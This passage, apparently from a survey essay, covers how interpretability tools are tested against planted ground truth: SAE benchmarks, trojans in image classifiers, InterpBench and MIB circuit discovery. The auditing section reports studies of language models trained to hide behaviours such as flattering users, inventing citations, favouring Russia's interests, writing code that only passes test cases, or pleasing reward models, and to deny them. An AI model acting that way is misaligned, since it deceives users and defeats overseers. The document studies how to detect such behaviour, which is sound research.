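In one experiment, researchers disabled transistors one at a time, much as components are ablated in interpretability research, and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, which leaves at most 385 that stopped only one or two. A researcher might call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be wrong even though the experiment correctly measured the effect of disabling the transistor, because these transistors perform simple operations,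 such as addition, that aren't specific to any game.

The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a neuron in the visual system might. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

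Jonas and Kording judged that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip, but they did not score the methods numerically against its design. They acknowledged that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Circuit researchers usually choose a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, so the games were a harder test in that respect. But the chip was easier to study than a brain, because it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any intervention.

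### Synthetic activations with known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to split another network's activations into features. Its encoder turns an activation vector, a, into a longer list of numbers called latents, f, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents that are active:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

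Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero, and â is the rebuilt vector. Training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating activations without a network. They choose a direction dᵢ for each feature, then build each activation vector by adding up the features that are active:

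a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

The number cᵢ is the strength of feature i, or zero if the feature is inactive, and b is a constant vector. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features are in superposition. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is also active. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

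Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, and treated every latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information that the SAEs missed was easy to read from the activations.

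These SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes a latent more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage realistic, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. But SAEs can also fail when they have as many latents as there are features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. Three designs explained between 67 and 73 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting, but in a second setting every design found only the most frequent features.

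Rebuilding activations accurately is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit SAE rebuilt the activations best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match with the features got worse. They concluded that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions. Features that often occur together cause a similar problem. If "doctor" and "hospital" are usually active at the same time, an SAE can rebuild most of the relevant vectors by activating one latent for the pair instead of two separate ones.

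Synthetic features can also test the quality measures that researchers use when they have no answer key. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and tested whether the usual measures gave higher scores to the SAEs that recovered more of the ground truth. One measure, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. Researchers remove the latents most associated with the unwanted clue (here, gender) and measure how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin removed many latents, this measure tended to give better scores to worse SAEs.

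For SAEs trained on a real language model, Gemma-2-2b, scores on the same measure and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both measures. The most reliable measure in the audit tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, and covers 113 data sets. Chanin could not check two other measures against the synthetic features, which have no meaning in words, because one needs natural text and the other needs a real language model.

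Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on their synthetic data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the data satisfy the assumption behind SAEs that every feature is a direction. This argument holds only if the data are no harder than real activations in other ways. They estimate that the synthetic features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. If such a model has far fewer features, the synthetic data are harder than real activations in that respect. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings.

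Even a perfect score on synthetic activations would say nothing about mechanisms, because no network is using the features to compute anything.

### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger in the input and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 labels. They altered a small share of the training images and then trained the classifier further. For instance, they pasted an emoji into one image in every 3,000 and changed that image's label. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

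| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji produces "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| The style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork produces "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Casper's group first tested 16 saliency tools, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. They gave the tools images that already contained a pasted trigger and compared the highlighted area with the trigger's position. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the classifier.

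A saliency tool can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the available images, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that create new images designed to produce a given answer. For each trojan, they showed people ten images from one method and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. One hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together.

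No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, though random guessing would be right only 12.5 per cent of the time. None worked reliably for the style triggers. The best methods included two that use an image generator to create patches that fool the classifier. People who saw every method's images did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

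These conditions were easier than a real investigation, because the methods were given the wrong answer that the trojan produces and participants only had to pick the trigger from a list. Casper's group add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But 12 trojans are a small sample, and the group warn against dismissing a tool because it fails this one test.

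A trojan's answer key contains the trigger and the response but not the units that connect them. Casper and colleagues found that images made to activate individual neurons inside the classifier were less helpful than images made to activate its final output. They suggest that the classifier recognises a trigger through many neurons acting together. This is plausible, but the answer key can't confirm it, because the neurons involved were determined by training and nobody recorded them.

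### Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, experimenters train a language model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask investigators to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that a tool's score is how much better investigators do with it than without it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human teams in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The techniques in the game included SAEs. But it was one game with one model, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

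Sheshadri's group replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

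The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
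|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

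The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. They use a second model to write prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

Tools that read or alter activations helped the agent with some models but not others. Five such tools raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

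Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They were among the better internal tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that current tools of this kind give investigating agents no clear gains.

### What a successful audit says about a tool

One of Sheshadri's cases shows why an audit's success rate doesn't measure how accurately a tool describes a model. The model was unusually sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs; with an SAE, it succeeded in 8. The SAE's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's replies then revealed the behaviour.

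Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE again produced relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the behaviour. The SAE's features were relevant in both cases, but only the first case contributed to its score.

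An inaccurate tool could also help an agent succeed. For example, a list of unrelated topics might prompt it to ask more varied questions. An experimenter could test for this by giving the agent the tool's output from a different model. If the success rate barely changed, the benefit would not have come from information about the model under investigation. If it fell, the experiment would show that the output carried useful information about the behaviour, but not that it correctly described the mechanism.

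*Pando* contains 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions according to a known decision tree. In one scenario, a model receives ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, but only one to four of the facts matter. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions, tries to work out the rule and then predicts 90 more.

The experimenters also control what the models say about themselves. Some learn to explain their real rule, some learn no explanation, and some learn to give a false explanation based on other facts. The table shows how accurately agents predicted the decisions with different kinds of help:

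| Help in addition to ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the most useful tools were gradients and relevance patching, a gradient-based method. Both estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. SAE features and circuit tracing were not meaningfully better than the ten decisions alone.

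Relevance patching, the best tool, revealed more than prediction accuracy reflects. Without explanations from the models, it raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent, but raised prediction accuracy by less than five points. An agent may know that a car's price matters without knowing the price at which the decision changes.

*Pando*'s answer key gives the exact rule for each model's decisions, so researchers can check which facts a tool identifies, but it does not specify which components apply the rule. *Pando* explicitly avoids claiming that the models store their rules as trees, and the two exclusive-or networks showed that different mechanisms can follow the same rule.

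### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If we can infer little about a mechanism from the behaviour's name, two models with the same behaviour could differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

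They then tried four tools: activation oracles; steering, which changes a model's activations to exaggerate its quirk; and two "lenses", which translate activations into words. In most cases, success varied substantially with the training method, even though the quirk was the same. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training data. They were generally much harder to find when a new model learned them by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. SAEs gave so little useful signal that Szablewski's group left them out of the main results.

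Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of *Pando*'s models, trained only to answer "yes" or "no", had become worse at ordinary conversation and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. They retrained 80 of these models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of the lost ability. The models that regained the most ability were also the ones on which the logit lens, one of the two lenses in Szablewski's study, improved most at helping an agent recover the rule.

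Wang and colleagues also found, in 19 of Szablewski's models, that the logit lens revealed a model's quirk more clearly the better the model did on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and the training method may have affected both the model's abilities and the way it stored the quirk. An experimenter who knows only the behaviour cannot tell whether that explains the correlations.

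## Does success on planted models carry over to ordinary trained models?

Szablewski and colleagues found that the same quirk could be easy or hard to detect depending on how they had trained it into a model. A tool that succeeds on one planted model may therefore fail on another, and researchers usually want to use the tool on a model in which nobody planted anything. To rely on it there, they need an argument with three premises:

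1. The planted label is a correct account of the test model.
2. The tool's account of the test model agrees with the label.
3. The test model resembles ordinary models in every respect that affects how well the tool works.

If the planted label is correct, the tool's account agrees with it, and the planted model resembles ordinary models, the tool should also give correct accounts of ordinary models. Experimenters can check the label by intervening on the network, and they can measure agreement directly. Resemblance is harder to check because it depends on the tool as well as the model. For example, the very small gradients in InterpBench's transformers may put edge attribution patching (EAP) at a disadvantage but don't affect ACDC, so the same model can be a fair test for ACDC but not for EAP.

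### When a failure counts against a tool

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in their models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The name is confusing, because the models are small, perform one task each and are in most ways an easy case. The reasoning is that ordinary models add difficulties, such as more components and more tasks, so a tool that fails on InterpBench is unlikely to succeed on them. Success on InterpBench is less informative, since the tool may have succeeded only because these difficulties were missing.

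Some failures, however, come from the test model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, has nothing to separate in a raw Tracr model, where no features share directions. SAEs are also designed for features that are usually inactive, but in `frac_prevs` the output variable is above zero at every position from the first "x" onwards. An SAE that represented this variable badly might still do well on the rarer features of a language model. Success would mean just as little, because a tool that simply returned each dimension as a feature would also find the variables. SynthSAEBench is a fairer test of SAEs because its features are sparse and overlapping.

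When a tool fails on a test model that violates one of its assumptions, the violation excuses the failure only if ordinary models satisfy that assumption. MofN, for example, requires weights that fall into a few groups. A test network with scattered weights would be unsuitable for it, but so would most networks trained from random initial weights, because their weights are scattered too.

### Planted rules that suit the tool

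Towell and Shavlik tried to explain why MofN's rules for recognising promoters were more accurate than those of programs that edit if-then rules directly. They ruled out that M-of-N rules can express more, since any such rule is equivalent to a longer list of ordinary ones. For instance, "at least three of these seven conditions" becomes 35 rules with three conditions each.

One of Towell and Shavlik's explanations was that each problem may have a "natural" language, in which its solution is shortest. A protein attaches to a promoter through hydrogen bonds at several possible sites, and the promoter can work if enough of these bonds form. A rule that counts conditions describes this directly. If the explanation is right, programs that edit ordinary rules should do better than MofN on problems whose solutions are lists of ordinary rules. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that problems about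 sequences often involve counting, so their two DNA tasks may have suited MofN unusually well. They called for tests on a wider range of data.

KBANN may also have contributed to the fit, because it gives every condition in a rule the same weight, which makes a counting rule easy to learn. SUBSET, which isn't designed to find M-of-N rules, found the same pattern in a network trained on all the promoter examples. Three of its rules for the minus-35 region together meant "at least two of three", and its rules for the minus-10 region came close to "at least three of seven". This is good evidence that the network had learned to count conditions, but the counting could have come from the biology or from the way KBANN builds units.

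The first limitation Towell and Shavlik list for MofN is that the network must be comprehensible before training. They were exploring the use of Nowlan and Hinton's method, which pulls weights into clusters, to train other networks. That would produce new networks that suit MofN, but it wouldn't help anyone understand an existing one. Saito and Nakano had already used a method similar to SUBSET to extract rules from a network that started from random weights. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, they got over 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

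RASP programs also suit circuit discovery, because Tracr turns their operations into heads and MLP layers, the parts that circuit discovery methods look for. An ordinary model might spread one step across many heads or use one head for several steps. Swapping one component's activations changed the answer far more often in InterpBench's indirect-object circuit than in GPT-2's, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or contain more redundancy. A method that looks for a few decisive components is better suited to the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues propose training future models with mechanisms assigned to subspaces, which would also test tools that look for structure within a component.

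### Comparing InterpBench with ordinarily trained transformers

Gupta's group used ACDC to test resemblance directly. For each task, they compared a Tracr model, a strictly trained model and a "natural" model trained on the task in the ordinary way, all of the same size. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their average activations, and measured how accurately the model then performed the task. ACDC rejects more components at higher thresholds, so accuracy usually falls as the threshold rises. They then calculated how closely two models' accuracies rose and fell together across thresholds.

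On 11 randomly selected tasks, the strictly trained models consistently correlated more strongly with the natural models than the Tracr models did. Gupta and colleagues report averages for only five tasks, which were 0.57 for Tracr, 0.80 for strict training and 0.86 for interchange training without the strictness loss. ACDC therefore behaves more as it does on a naturally trained model when it is run on a strictly trained model than on a Tracr model. The strictness loss may make the models slightly less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support that claim.

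Two models' accuracies can be highly correlated without being similar. If one model's accuracy were half the other's at every threshold, the correlation would still be 1. Gupta's group also compared accuracies averaged over the thresholds for all 16 main tasks, and the strictly trained models were again closest to the natural ones. This largely answers the objection.

The comparison can't establish that ACDC finds the right circuit in a natural model, because nobody knows what that circuit is. ACDC could find the correct edges in one model and the wrong edges in another, and still leave both with similar accuracy. The natural models were also small transformers that performed the same single tasks as the planted ones. At most, the result supports applying findings from planted models to ordinarily trained models of the same size and purpose. It doesn't test whether those findings apply to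 language models.

### Do the best methods on a planted model also do best on language models?

The most direct evidence on whether success carries over comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests the same circuit discovery methods on a planted model and on four language models. The planted model performs the indirect-object task with a known circuit, so the benchmark can score methods on it by edge AUROC. The language models range from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Their tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

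There is no answer key for the language models, so Mueller and colleagues measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced each model's preference for the right answer. They call the result the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, so the best CMD is 0. A faithfulness of either 0.8 or 1.2 at every circuit size would give a CMD of 0.2. Mueller's group estimated the integral from ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges.

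The table shows results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned edge masks (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
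| EAP-IG, varying input embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Ablating every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The best method on the planted model, EAP-IG with varying activations, was also among the best on both language models, and the two node methods were mediocre or poor on all three. But some other methods ranked differently on the planted model than on the language models. EAP with mean ablation came second on the planted model, ahead of EAP with corrupted inputs, but corrupted inputs gave the better CMD in all 11 combinations of language model and task. The version of EAP-IG that varies input embeddings had the best average results on the language models but only tied for sixth on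 the planted one.

Ablating every edge separately was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the planted model. This conflicts with the idea that a method that fails on a simple planted circuit will also fail on a language model. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the uneven results: the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place.

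A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rounded scores in the table, excluding the random scores, give a correlation of about −0.03 between the planted model and GPT-2 and 0.65 between the planted model and Qwen-2.5. The two language models agree only moderately, at 0.47. Most of their disagreement comes from the method that ablates every edge separately. Without that method, the correlation between the language models rises to 0.89, while the planted model's correlations are 0.35 with GPT-2 and 0.58 with Qwen-2.5, so its ranking is related to the language models' rankings but less closely than those are to each other.

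These correlations are imprecise because they come from one planted model and at most ten methods. They also compare different measures, AUROC for the planted model and CMD for the ordinary ones. Unlike AUROC, CMD depends mostly on large circuits, because circuits with up to a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the range of sizes it covers. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 10 per cent of the edges and everything from 20 per cent upwards would have a CMD of about 0.15, the same as EAP with corrupted inputs on Qwen-2.5. Mueller's group also calculated CMD with corrupted inputs, which favours methods that use corrupted inputs to find circuits. Calculating CMD for the planted model as well would help separate the effects of the measure and the model.

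Later results don't settle the question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight new circuit discovery methods to MIB. None of these methods has a score on the planted model. One entry used the scores from EAP-IG to initialize Edge Pruning, which had recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly. On the indirect object task, its CMD was 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for Qwen-2.5, the same as for EAP-IG alone. For GPT-2, it did better than EAP-IG alone on MIB's other measure, which rewards circuits for performing the task well even if they outperform the full model.

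The competition also showed that success on one language model may not carry over to another. A method that Brunello and colleagues designed to measure the effects of whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. On Qwen-2.5, it had a CMD of 0.57 for the same task, not much better than the 0.72 for random scores. Testing a tool only on GPT-2 therefore carries a risk similar to testing it only on planted models.

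In a second part of MIB, the results of synthetic and ordinary tests agree better. Mueller's group used interchange intervention accuracy to test how well different methods locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For the answer's position in easy ARC questions, average accuracy on Gemma-2 was 76 per cent with distributed alignment search, 63 per cent when selecting from the model's own dimensions and 54 per cent when selecting from SAE features. In the synthetic activations, SAEs had also missed features that supervised classifiers could easily detect. The tests measure different things, but in this case the SAEs' failure on data designed to suit them was a useful warning about how they would perform on language models.

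### How test cases get selected

A mechanism can enter InterpBench only if someone can write it in RASP, Tracr can compile it and strict training succeeds. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs, but only 8 succeeded. This kind of selection can inflate a tool's score.

Suppose researchers write 50 simple programs and 50 complicated ones, and training succeeds on 40 of the simple programs and 10 of the complicated ones. The benchmark then contains only those 50 circuits. A tool that finds 90 per cent of simple circuits and 40 per cent of complicated ones will find 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. On all 100 programs, the rate would be 65 per cent. Towell and Shavlik's results have the same limitation, because their charts omit the damaged theories that the network couldn't learn.

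Tests on language models also use selected cases. Mueller and colleagues focused on tasks that a given model got right at least 75 per cent of the time, and in the part about variables they removed every example the model got wrong. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they may not apply to the question of why a model makes mistakes.

A planted circuit is also easier to find when the model performs only one task. The components outside the circuit have no other function in an InterpBench model, whereas in a language model they may track grammar, topic or style, and changing a name can alter their activations without affecting the answer. A language model also has many more components. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, while InterpBench's indirect-object model has 24. Gupta's group suggest planting many circuits in each model, which would give the unused components other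 functions and supply more test cases.

### Learning the benchmark's habits

A method that learns from planted labels may rely on peculiarities of the planted models. If the strictness loss has made a component's output nearly constant, its signals on the original and corrupted inputs will be almost identical, which strongly suggests that its edges are false. Tan and colleagues' graph neural network could learn this pattern in training and use it on the test models, because they all went through strict training. Keeping similar programs on the same side of the split doesn't prevent this. A simple control would be to rank the edges only by how much their signals change. If that did nearly as well, the graph network's success would be weak evidence that it could find circuits in a language model.

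Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. They recommend tests on larger, real models, using measures such as faithfulness where there is no known circuit.

Methods that don't learn from labels can still adapt to a benchmark if researchers repeatedly adjust their settings to improve its scores. Mueller's group therefore keep part of MIB's data private and, for the indirect-object task, use names and objects there that don't appear in the public examples. They also included multiple-choice and ARC questions, which interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied, because they feared that progress on familiar tasks might not extend to others. These precautions help guard against tuning to particular examples and tasks, but researchers can still tune their methods to the benchmark's models because they know which ones it uses. A planted benchmark could also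 hold back models made in a different way, such as ones compiled with ALTA or trained without the strictness loss.

### Is an imperfect test better than none?

Defenders of planted models can accept all these limitations and reply that a tool that has never been tested against a known answer has even weaker support. A researcher who applies such a tool to a language model also has to assume that the model resembles those on which the tool works, but has no example of the tool recovering a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about earlier comparisons of circuit discovery methods, which relied mostly on manually identified circuits.

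Geng and colleagues found that the more faithful of two circuits was sometimes the worse one, so faithfulness can't replace a known answer. Mueller and colleagues included a planted model in MIB partly because they couldn't say what the best or worst possible CMD would be for a realistic network. Since they knew the planted model's circuit, they could at least measure how well each method separated true edges from false ones.

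MIB's arithmetic results are hard to interpret because the model's true algorithm is unknown. Mueller's group assumed that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and looked for a variable that records the carry. Distributed alignment search, the model's own dimensions, principal components and SAE features all did badly on Gemma-2, reaching at most 44 per cent accuracy even in the best layer. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma-2 may add in some other way, as Claude did when Anthropic traced its arithmetic. Testing the same methods on a model trained to carry the one would show which of them can find such a variable when it exists.
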